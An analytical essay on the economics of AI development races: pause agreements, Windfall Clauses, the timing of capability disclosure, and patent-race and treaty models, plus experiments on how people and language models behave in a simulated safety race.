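An agreement can become unstable even when the gap doesn't change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Both gain from the pause, but each could secretly resume, so they pay for monitoring. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's ideas, and that contribution shrinks as the follower gets closer.

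During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, so the later a follower broke the agreement, the faster it would catch up. By the end of the second year, it would need less than six months. The leader would have less time to react, so the countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them, and voluntary cooperation breaks down even though neither has learned anything new about the other's capabilities. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost 32 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't start at all. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts.

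### When the leader might lose

Withdrawal is so attractive in the clause model because the leader is certain to win. Suppose instead that the leader had only an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that both firms would be completely careful with no clause. With *e* at 0.5, the leader would get 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90, by leaving, compared with 1 for a leader that was sure to win. It would then keep a full pledge if *w* were no higher than 0.1, whereas a leader that was sure to win would keep one only if *w* were zero.

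With other commitments, luck can instead encourage the laggard to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a possible outcome called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it is so likely to win that it has no need to take risks, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader.

Suppose that in the model the loser gets nothing, decisiveness *m* is 10 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it also pauses and an 18 per cent chance if it races. It will join the pause only if a disaster is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the two were level, the threshold would be 1.6, so in this case revealing a large gap makes the laggard less willing to pause.

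A Windfall Clause avoids much of this problem because it gives the laggard something when it loses. Under a full pledge, the laggard gets 1 − *w* whoever wins, whereas a pause alone gives it a 5 per cent chance of the prize. A leader may therefore have to offer a weaker rival a share of the winnings to get it to accept a pause.

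## Is it better to agree before or after capabilities are known?

A firm that signed a Windfall Clause early often wants to leave once it learns that it is ahead. Insurance has a similar weakness, because people can insure each other against bad luck only while they don't know whose luck will be bad.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines people whose future wealth depends on something uncertain, such as the weather. If they trade before they know the outcome, each can give up some wealth in good outcomes for more in bad ones. If someone announces the weather before they trade, the lucky ones have no reason to take part. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse people would pay someone who knew the outcome to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists call the harm from early disclosure the Hirshleifer effect.

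### A prize that firms share only in ignorance

Suppose two firms are equally likely to win a prize of $100 billion, and each values money at the square root of the amount in billions, so the first billions matter more than the last. A firm that keeps whatever it wins has an even chance of a value of 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If the firms agree to split the prize, each gets $50 billion for certain, which has a value of about 7.07, so both sign the agreement.

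If the firms learn who will win before they sign, the winner refuses, because winning gives it a utility of 10 and sharing gives it only 7.07. Before the news, each firm therefore expects an average utility of 5, the same as it would get from a certain $25 billion. Each firm would give up as much as half of its $50 billion share to delay the news until both had signed.

News about capabilities that arrives after signing does no harm if the contract is binding, because the winner still has to pay even if it regrets the deal.

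In the race models, firms care only about their average payoff, so insurance alone is worth nothing to them. They gain from an agreement because it makes the race safer. Hirshleifer also allows for news that helps people use their resources better, and this benefit can outweigh the lost insurance. A firm uses news in this way when it learns it is far ahead and slows down.

People may also want news because they are overconfident. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run and gives society information worth $5. An owner who expected to make $90 from it wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners might share the cost if each was sure of having the fastest horse. Overconfident AI developers might likewise all welcome public tests.

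### When countries learn how much is at stake

Economists have worked out the effects of timing in most detail for climate treaties. No world government can make countries join, so economists look for a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Their models differ in when countries learn the facts. With no learning, countries join and act without knowing them. With full learning, countries know them before deciding whether to join. With partial learning, countries join first and learn them before acting, like firms that sign an early Windfall Clause.

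In *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008), each country either pollutes or cuts its pollution. A country that pollutes gains 1 and does damage *d* to every country, itself included. The damage is the same for all countries, but they don't know whether it is high or low.

Treaty members act together, so *n* members cut their pollution only if *nd* is at least 1. The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition, because each member knows that the rest would go back to polluting if it left. A member of a larger treaty could leave, and the others would keep cutting their pollution.

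Take ten countries, with *d* equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.6. A treaty has five members if they know that *d* is 0.22 and two if they know it is 0.6. If they know only the average, 0.41, it has three. The countries' combined payoff would be 0 if all ten cut their pollution and would average −31 if none did. The treaties fall between these:

| When countries learn the damage | Average number of members | Combined payoff |
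|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 3 | −21.7 |
| **Before joining** | 3.5 | −23.0 |
| **After joining, before acting** | 2 | −26.0 |

Learning before joining makes the treaty larger on average, but the countries do worse because the extra members join when pollution does little harm and stay away when it does the most. Learning after joining is worse still in this example, because only two countries join and they cut pollution only if the damage is high.

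Partial learning can also help. Kolstad's *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003), a draft that uses the same model as a 2007 article, finds that a second, larger treaty may become stable if high damage is unlikely enough. In its example, a treaty of five countries also holds once the chance of low damage reaches 80 per cent, because a country that left would probably cause the other four to start polluting again. But the treaty of two remains stable, and the model does not determine which treaty the countries will form. Kolstad and Ulph's *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (2011) finds that the result is best without learning for most parameter values.

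This pessimism depends on giving countries only two choices. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (2009; journal version 2013), Finus and Pintassilgo let each country choose how much to cut. When only the common level of benefits is uncertain, three countries join whatever they learn, and learning raises their combined payoff because they can match their cuts to the benefits. An agreement to pause AI development resembles the all-or-nothing model, while one that lets firms adjust their safety levels is closer to Finus and Pintassilgo's.

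Some historical evidence supports waiting until the common facts are clear. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of international public health agreements. Cooper argued that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while they were unsure of the benefits and disagreed about which measures would work. AI developers that disagree about how dangerous their technology is may have the same difficulty, and ignorance of who is ahead would not remove it.

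### When countries learn who gains

Learning who benefits has a different effect. In a 1998 model by Na and Shin, which Kolstad and Ulph summarise, three countries know their total benefits from a treaty but not how those benefits will be split among them. If they never find out, all three join. If they find out before joining, at most two do. Kolstad and Ulph add that treaties in models of this kind rarely have more than three members, so Na and Shin's treaty includes everyone partly because they chose only three countries.

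The payoffs in Finus and Pintassilgo show why an agreement among all countries fails once they know how much each benefits. Each country receives its benefit rate multiplied by the total emissions cuts, minus half the square of its own cut. Suppose three countries have rates of 1, 2 and 3. Before they know which rate is theirs, each expects a rate of 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, and Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins.

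Once the countries know their rates, their payoffs are these:

| Benefit rate | All three in the treaty | This country leaves | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| **2** | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| **3** | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| **Total** | 54 | 51 | 29 |

The country with a rate of 1 leaves the treaty because it would make a third of the effort for a sixth of the benefit. No treaty between two countries is stable either, so the combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

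Transfers, or payments between members, can keep the countries in the treaty. If they all stay, they get 54 in total, which is more than the 51 needed to give each one what it could get by leaving. If the country with a rate of 3 pays 12 to the country with a rate of 1, they end up with 24 and 12, and neither wants to leave.

When there are many countries, payments between treaty members can reverse the effect of learning. Finus and Pintassilgo find that when only the division of benefits is uncertain and members can't pay each other, four or more countries do best if they never learn their shares and worst if they learn them before joining. If members can pay each other, learning before joining gives the best result with ten or more countries. A treaty saves more money when its members are unequal, because it spreads the work evenly instead of leaving most of it to those with the most to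 gain. Payments let members share this saving, so the treaty can keep more than three members.

When both the level and the division of benefits are uncertain, early learning ranks best with five or more countries, provided that members can pay each other. Without payments, it ranks worst whenever there are fewer than 29 countries. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning in a climate model with transfers and realistic differences between regions.

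Kolstad's draft concludes that treaties would be the same size whether all countries share one level of damage or each country's level is drawn separately. Its argument relies on averages, which don't determine what a treaty's members will do. With the damage figures used earlier, a treaty of three would cut pollution half the time if the level were shared, but seven times in eight if the levels were drawn separately. What a country expects from joining therefore differs between the two cases.

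### How far treaties resemble races

Some of these assumptions also hold in the race models, where the players begin with equal prospects and care about average payoffs, and nobody can force them to join.

But a firm outside a safety agreement might win the race because its rivals slowed down, whereas a country outside a pollution treaty benefits from its neighbours' cuts but doesn't beat them by polluting. Three countries out of ten can also reduce pollution without the rest, while three careful firms achieve little if a fourth hurries and wins. The coalition sizes in the treaty models therefore can't be used to predict how many AI firms would sign a safety commitment, or how many signatures would be enough.

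The effect of learning who gains carries over to AI races, because it requires only that players expect equal shares beforehand and would reject unequal ones afterwards. The remedy, payments between players, carries over only in part, because firms can share profits more easily than control of a very powerful AI. Finus and Pintassilgo also assume that payments cost nothing to arrange and that everyone makes them, but a firm that has just won may be unwilling to pay.

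Countries in these models also learn the same facts at the same time. But AI developers know more about their own systems than their rivals do, so they can often choose when to reveal their capabilities.

### Would firms reveal their capabilities by choice?

A firm that can prove how capable it is may find it hard to stay silent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises the reasoning, which goes back to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Suppose five firms have capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and investors value each firm at the capability they believe it has. A firm can prove its capability or say nothing, but it can't lie.

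If no firm discloses its level, investors assume each is average, at 3, so the firms at 4 and 5 prove that they are better. The average of the silent firms is then 2, so the firm at 3 discloses too, and the firm at 2 soon follows. Only the weakest firm stays silent, and investors can infer its level from its silence. This process is called unravelling.

Disclosure can stop early if some firms have no way to prove their level. If half of the firms at each level lack proof, investors can't be sure why a firm is silent. Firms at levels 1 and 2 then stay silent even when they have proof, and investors value a silent firm at about 2.6. This case probably describes AI developers better, since a firm may have no convincing test of its newest model or may not want to pay for one.

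Unravelling also requires that firms want to look strong, and in a race they don't always. Take two firms in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity *e* at 0.5 and the capability range μ at 2. A firm with a capability of 1.8 expects a payoff of 0.95 if each firm knows only its own capability, but 0.79 if both capabilities are public, because its rival may be close behind. A firm with a capability of 0.2 expects 0.32 if capabilities are private and 0.41 if they are public. It will probably lose either way, but a stronger rival that can see how weak it is will be more careful. The weak firm would therefore prefer that both capabilities be public, while the strong firm would rather keep them private. These figures compare a race in which no firm reveals its capability with one in which every firm does, so they don't show whether one firm would reveal its capability by itself.

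Proof of strength can also make a rival change its plans, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose developing the product takes an average of 12 months with the old technology, while finding the new one takes 6 months and developing the product with it takes another 3. Once one firm has found the new technology, a rival that keeps looking for it has a 17 per cent chance of winning, compared with 20 per cent if it immediately falls back on the old one. A firm that announces its discovery therefore helps its rival choose the better plan.

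The firm could patent the discovery and sell its rival a licence, which would speed up innovation. But Kim and Poggi find that firms keep discoveries secret if the prize is large enough and the law gives strong protection to rivals who independently made the same discovery. The prize in an AI race is very large, so firms may well keep breakthroughs secret, although the result also depends on that legal protection.

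Sometimes a firm has to negotiate with whoever sees the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases in which the other side, if fully informed, would offer terms barely better than no deal. It finds that the informed party can then do about as well by choosing what to reveal as by committing in advance to a reporting policy. But depending on what the other side expects, the informed party can also end up worse off than if it had no proof to show. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) likewise identifies conditions under which selective disclosure works as well as an advance commitment. So a leader that can prove its lead won't necessarily reveal all of it, or benefit from having the option.

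### Revealing secrets on condition

Disclosing information to prove one thing sometimes reveals something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to check, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then exploit in an attack.

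Let the territory be worth 1 and a war cost each side 0.1. The second country has a one in five chance of being strong, and it would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.3 if weak. The first country could keep the peace for certain by offering 0.7 of the territory, but it does better on average by offering 0.2, which only a weak opponent accepts. A strong opponent fights, and then the first country gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.7.

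If the second country could prove its strength, the two countries could agree to split the territory 0.2 to 0.8, and each would be 0.1 better off than at war. But if the second country would lose more than 0.1 from an attack on its weak point, it will keep the inspectors out and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosing only to a party that has already committed itself. Each side chooses a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device before acting. The second country's device lets the inspectors in only if the first country's device commits it to accepting the split and leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, the second country reveals nothing and punishes the first.

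With such devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure while the others punished it. Each player judges this knowing its own secrets but not the others'. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. If the devices can't verify secrets, the players can reach fewer outcomes, because the agreement must also leave nobody with a reason to lie. For instance, a weak country might claim to be strong to get 0.8 of the territory.

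For AI firms, this means a developer could agree to prove its capability only to rivals already bound to a safety commitment. But a reachable outcome may depend on a frightening threat. The earlier leader, which was 0.4 ahead, preferred the 0.80 it got with no clause to the 0.60 it would get under a full pledge. Now suppose the laggard has bound itself to take no precautions unless the leader signs. To win without signing, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.4, which would give it only 0.40, so it signs. If it refused and the laggard carried out its threat, the risk of disaster would be 60 per cent.

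DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that their devices need. One of their ideas is for AI agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on information that another agent had refused to disclose. Companies can't read each other's intentions this way, but two firms could imitate part of the arrangement by giving their test results to a third party that releases them only after both have signed an agreement.

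### What a signature gives away

Even a firm that discloses nothing may reveal its position by signing or refusing to sign an agreement, as O'Keefe and colleagues noted for the Windfall Clause. For example, in a simpler agreement, two firms promise to take every precaution and to draw lots for which of them wins. With *e* at 0.5, the agreement is worth 0.75 to each firm.

If the firms decide before they know anything about capabilities, and each will later learn only its own, both sign, because the race would be worth only 0.61 to them.

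Suppose each firm knows its own capability before it decides whether to sign, and μ is 2. The agreement takes effect only if both firms sign, so a firm has to consider how it would do against a rival weak enough to sign. The strongest firm willing to sign would beat any other willing firm, so the draw can only lower its chance of winning. It signs anyway because its own victory would be dangerous without the agreement. A firm of capability *x* would win with a safety level of *x*/1.5, which is below 0.75 when *x* is below 1.125.

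About 56 per cent of firms are weak enough to sign, and both firms sign in 32 per cent of races. Without an agreement, the average risk in those races would be 50 per cent, because both firms are fairly weak. The agreement therefore lowers the overall risk from 19 to about 3 per cent, even though it usually fails to take effect. Signing before capabilities were known would have lowered the risk to zero.

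This calculation assumes that firms race after a failed agreement as if they had learned nothing from it. But a refusal would show that a firm's capability was above 1.125, and each firm might adjust its safety level in response. Investors could draw the same conclusion, so a firm with a capability of 1 might refuse just to look stronger. To discourage this, the firms could submit their decisions to a third party that publishes only whether the agreement has taken effect. If it failed, a firm that had signed would still know that its rival had refused, but investors would not know which firm had refused.

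## What do leaders and laggards do once they know the gap?

Firms that learn the capability gap must decide how to race, whether or not they have signed a safety commitment. In the 2013 race model, a laggard always stays in because racing costs it nothing. Real development costs billions, so a firm that learns it is far behind might drop out to save money. It might instead take more risks, because it expects to lose if it is careful. Economists who study patents have mostly examined dropping out, while work on dangerous technologies has concentrated on risk-taking.

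### When a laggard gives up

In a patent race, the first firm to complete an invention gets the exclusive right to it, and the others lose whatever they have spent. Suppose that two firms work equally fast, that discoveries come at random and cost a firm $10 billion each on average, and that one firm needs just one more discovery to win. Whether its rival should keep going depends on how many discoveries the rival still needs:

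| Discoveries the rival needs | Its chance of winning | Its expected spending | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| **2** | 25% | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |
| **3** | 12.5% | $8.75 billion | $70 billion |

If the prize is $25 billion, two level firms race, but a firm that is one discovery behind quits.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with even an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of the race. If progress is steady and the leader can match any rival's pace, a laggard that starts a day behind can't catch up, so it does better to spend nothing.

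The result depends on whether the laggard can "leapfrog", which means going from a longer expected time until the invention than its rival's to a shorter one. Suppose the firm that needs two discoveries finds another route that needs only one, though that discovery takes twice as long on average as each of the original two. Its chance of winning rises from 25 to 33 per cent, and it will now race for any prize above $20 billion, so it stays in when the prize is $25 billion.

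Harris and Vickers model races in which firms choose how hard to work. In their 1985 model, where progress is certain, a laggard drops out once the leader is far enough ahead, and the leader then finishes at the pace it would choose without a rival. In their 1987 model, where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

This theory gives little reason to expect the main AI developers to drop out. The lead on public tests has changed hands within weeks, so leapfrogging seems possible, and the prize may be enormous compared with the cost of staying in the race. In the example, a firm would keep racing for a $1 trillion prize even if it needed six discoveries and its rival needed one.

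If a laggard did give up, the race would probably be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. They also warn that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, so accurate news that the gap is small could lead a state that had feared a large one to invest less.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait until they understand a dangerous technology or deploy it early. Knowledge has three levels, and at the top level the technology is safe and always works. Below that, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but less likely to cause a disaster. Each state always knows the other's level, and the payoffs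 follow the same scale of enmity as before.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can build only the weaker version, and it understands that version less well than the leader does. With settings from Stafford and colleagues' main illustration, one attempt to deploy the weaker version could turn out like this:

| | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
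| **Leader** | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| **Laggard** | 3% | 11% | 86% |

The laggard is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Solving the model with these numbers shows that the laggard still deploys if enmity *e* is above about 0.79, because the leader will probably win if the laggard waits, and the laggard finds that nearly as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, the overall risk is 41 per cent. If the laggard caught up, both states would deploy the weaker version with the leader's level of understanding, and the risk would fall to 7 per cent.

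At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 per cent whether or not it catches up. If enmity is below about 0.14, nobody deploys anything until it is safe.

Even a laggard with high enmity gambles only if its technology has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise it waits, however much it fears losing. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a laggard is dangerous when it is both frustrated and capable.

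In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard that catches up makes a race with public information more dangerous, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up has also learned how to deploy the same power more safely. The two models therefore give opposite advice about helping a hostile laggard that can already build something usable.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. They caution against both as general policies and suggest trying to reduce enmity instead, because lower enmity never increases the risk in their model.

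Making the technology safer sometimes raises the overall risk of disaster. In another illustration, with *e* at 0.3, a state's most powerful version causes a disaster 22 per cent of the time. This risk stops both states from deploying anything while there is a gap, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The overall risk is about 4 per cent. If safety research lowers the 22 per cent to 16, the laggard becomes willing to deploy its most powerful version, so the leader deploys its own first. The overall risk rises to about 17 per cent.

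Effort costs nothing in the model, so a laggard can't save money by leaving the race, unlike in patent-race theory. A laggard that holds back is waiting to learn more, and it would resume racing if it caught up.

### Sharing discoveries to stop a race

A leader might also persuade the laggard to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing one powerful technology. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

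In their model, two states do research that produces useful everyday AI and may eventually produce a breakthrough, "transformative AI". Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same, but it keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and the race resumes.

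The leader gains certainty that it will get the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents. Whether this is enough to hold the pact together depends on the gap. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the gap has to be exactly two discoveries:

| Gap | Does the leader keep the pact? | Does the laggard keep the pact? |
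|---|---|---|
| **1 discovery** | Yes | No |
| **2 discoveries** | Yes | Yes |
| **3 or more** | No | Yes |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of reaching the breakthrough first to give that chance up. A leader three or more discoveries ahead has little to fear from a race, and by withholding one discovery it keeps a larger share of the profits from everyday AI, worth about 8.6 times the cost of a period of research.

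The laggard in this example would never drop out without a pact, however far behind it was. Each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery that is worth about 8.6 to the laggard, even if the leader already has it. The expected gain of 3.4 is well above the research cost of 1 plus the laggard's expected accident losses of 0.25. If everyday AI were less valuable, a laggard that was far enough behind would stop without a pact, as in a patent race. Everyday AI can also be so valuable that no gap supports a pact.

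Raising the stakes of the breakthrough can make the pact easier to sustain, because a leader with more to lose will keep sharing even when the gap is larger.

Paying the laggard works less well than sharing discoveries with it. If the leader pays once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and the laggard will foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the pact.

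The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing, but the published summary of *The IAEA Solution* reports that the pact can also work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Deciding what counts as one discovery may be a harder practical problem. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

The pact has an advantage over a Windfall Clause because the laggard receives something throughout the race and doesn't have to trust the winner to pay afterwards. But a leader will commit to the pact only after learning that its rival is close, and will want to withdraw if the gap grows.

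### Which gaps allow a pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the capability gap Δ is an explicit variable. Let *P* be the probability that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice, and let *C* be how bad a disaster is compared with how good a safe win is. When the loser gets nothing and decisiveness *m* is 10, a state will match its rival's pause if

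*C* ≥ 5.18*P* − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ 19.7*P* − 1.

The second condition is stricter because a state that pauses alone makes its rival much more likely to win. A growing gap lowers *P* for the leader and raises it for the laggard, which makes a pause easier to get from the leader and harder to get from the laggard.

Suppose a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. These outcomes are then stable:

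| Gap | What the states do | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Both pause or both race | 0 or 15% |
| **0.1** | Both race | 15% |
| **0.2** | Leader pauses, laggard races | 6% |
| **0.3** | Leader pauses, laggard races | 3% |
| **0.5** | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.4% |

Equally capable states can keep a pause if they trust each other. At a capability gap of 0.1, the leader and laggard can't keep one, because the laggard would race even if the leader paused, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to let the laggard race alone. From 0.2 upwards, the outcome is what the paper calls "Subversion", and the laggard's chance of winning falls as the gap grows. Even the weakest laggard would join a pause if a disaster were more than about 4.2 times as bad as a safe win is good.

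In these examples, both states know the gap. The paper conjectures that a pause would be stable in more cases if they were less sure of it, and the example supports this. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.1, but neither knows which. Each has an even chance of being the leader. If the other pauses, each has an expected payoff of 0.50 from pausing and about 0.43 from racing, so both can keep the pause. If they learn who is ahead, the laggard gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.34 by racing, so the pause collapses and the risk rises from zero to 15 per cent. Not knowing who is ahead doesn't guarantee a pause, however, because it is also stable for both to race.

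The model allows only two choices, and a racing state takes the same 15 per cent risk however large the gap is. A laggard in the model can't become more reckless as it falls further behind, so the model may understate the danger when the gap is large.

### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they can see the gap. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant represented a company racing against one other participant.

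In every round, the two players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with more steps won 100 units of money, worth £2, and if the two tied, they split the prize.

Each round also paid a small amount. A safe choice earned 1 unit against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment group. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers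 faced none. Players could see both companies' choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress throughout the race, so they knew the gap.

A player who made the same choice in every round would earn these amounts on average:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe against a safe rival** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against a safe rival** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
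| **Safe against an unsafe rival** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Unsafe against an unsafe rival** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, always being unsafe was the better of these two plans whatever the rival did. In the other two groups, matching the rival was better. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices. Against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win by half a step, and it would earn about 97 units even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

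The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but after the first round both groups made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent group made them 64 per cent of the time. That group took part after the first results had come in, and 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Some of the difference may therefore come from who took part. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how often they were unsafe in the race.

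The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who had just been safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe as they were if the rival had been safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 per cent.

The effect of the gap was weaker and depended on what both players had just done. These figures follow from the paper's fullest regression:

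| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| **Both safe** | −26% |
| **Only the rival unsafe** | −8% |
| **Only the player unsafe** | +19% |
| **Both unsafe** | +23% |

When both players had just been safe, a player with a 50 per cent chance of making an unsafe choice when level would have a 57 per cent chance when a step behind. This result best fits the paper's title, but it is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates instead suggest that leaders are more likely than laggards to be unsafe again.

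The researchers acknowledge that they looked for effects of the rival's conduct and of the gap only after their original predictions had failed. They describe both as associations, not proof that one choice caused the next. The evidence for copying a rival is much stronger than the evidence for an effect of the gap. It also fits earlier experiments with repeated games, in which many people treat others as they have been treated. If AI developers behave similarly, news that a rival is cutting corners could do more harm than news that it is ahead.

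### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, had seven AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, their average rates of unsafe choices differed widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
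| **Three Gemini Flash models** | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to people's, but its choices follow a different pattern. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, while the gap carried 14 per cent for people and 33 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

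Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in how much it relied on the rival's last move, which carried 51 per cent of the weight. Claude Opus 5 ignored the gap. It was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. People were unsafe more than half the time even at the highest risk.

People also varied more in how they played than Claude did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns and found people in all of them. Almost every Claude game followed one of two patterns, both of which began with two safe choices.

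The study also ran races with three to five players, using the two smaller GPT models. For GPT-5-nano, the effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. In some races, the researchers told it that the head of its company had a particular attitude to risk:

| GPT-5-nano's instructions | Unsafe when leading or tied for the lead | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attitude to risk given** | 20% | 30% | 33% |
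| **Most risk-seeking attitudes** | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when told to seek risk it took more when it was ahead. According to the paper, this reversal may not be a response to the lead, because a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano, with no instruction about risk, was unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in every position.

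It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Five of the seven main models were small or fast versions, so the results are weak evidence of how the most capable systems would play. They are also weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, because a sentence about the executive's attitude to risk could change a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 percentage points or more.

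### Did the laggards give up or cut corners?

The experiments can't show whether players who fell behind gave up or gambled on catching up, because either response could lead to the same unsafe choices. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival did, and only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who had given up on winning should therefore have chosen unsafe development every time, because it paid more and carried no risk. A player who still hoped to catch up also had reason to choose it, because it was faster.

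In patent-race theory, a firm gives up by stopping its spending. Players in the two experiments could not do this, because they could not pay to develop faster or leave the race and keep the money. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, while in the models of dangerous technology a disaster hurts everyone. Laggards therefore had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness, and leaders had no reason to rush to win before a laggard did something dangerous.

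The gap also depended on the players' own choices. Players who like taking risks choose unsafe development, move ahead and then probably choose it again, while cautious players fall behind and stay cautious. This makes leaders look more reckless than laggards even if the gap has no effect on anyone's behavior. This pattern could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind, and the regressions can correct for it only partly because they include little of each player's earlier history.

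The experiments also don't show whether knowing the gap changes how players behave. Every player could see the rival's progress, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. To find out, researchers could give one player in each pair a random head start, then tell only half the pairs who was ahead and by how much. If players could also pay for faster development or leave with their money, the results would show how often a laggard gives up when it learns the gap, and how often it gambles.

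## Can a joint slowdown last if rivals' progress is seen late?

Players in the race experiments could see their rival's position after every round. AI developers often see it later, when a rival releases a model that its staff have already used for weeks or months. A firm that had agreed to slow down could race in secret during that time.

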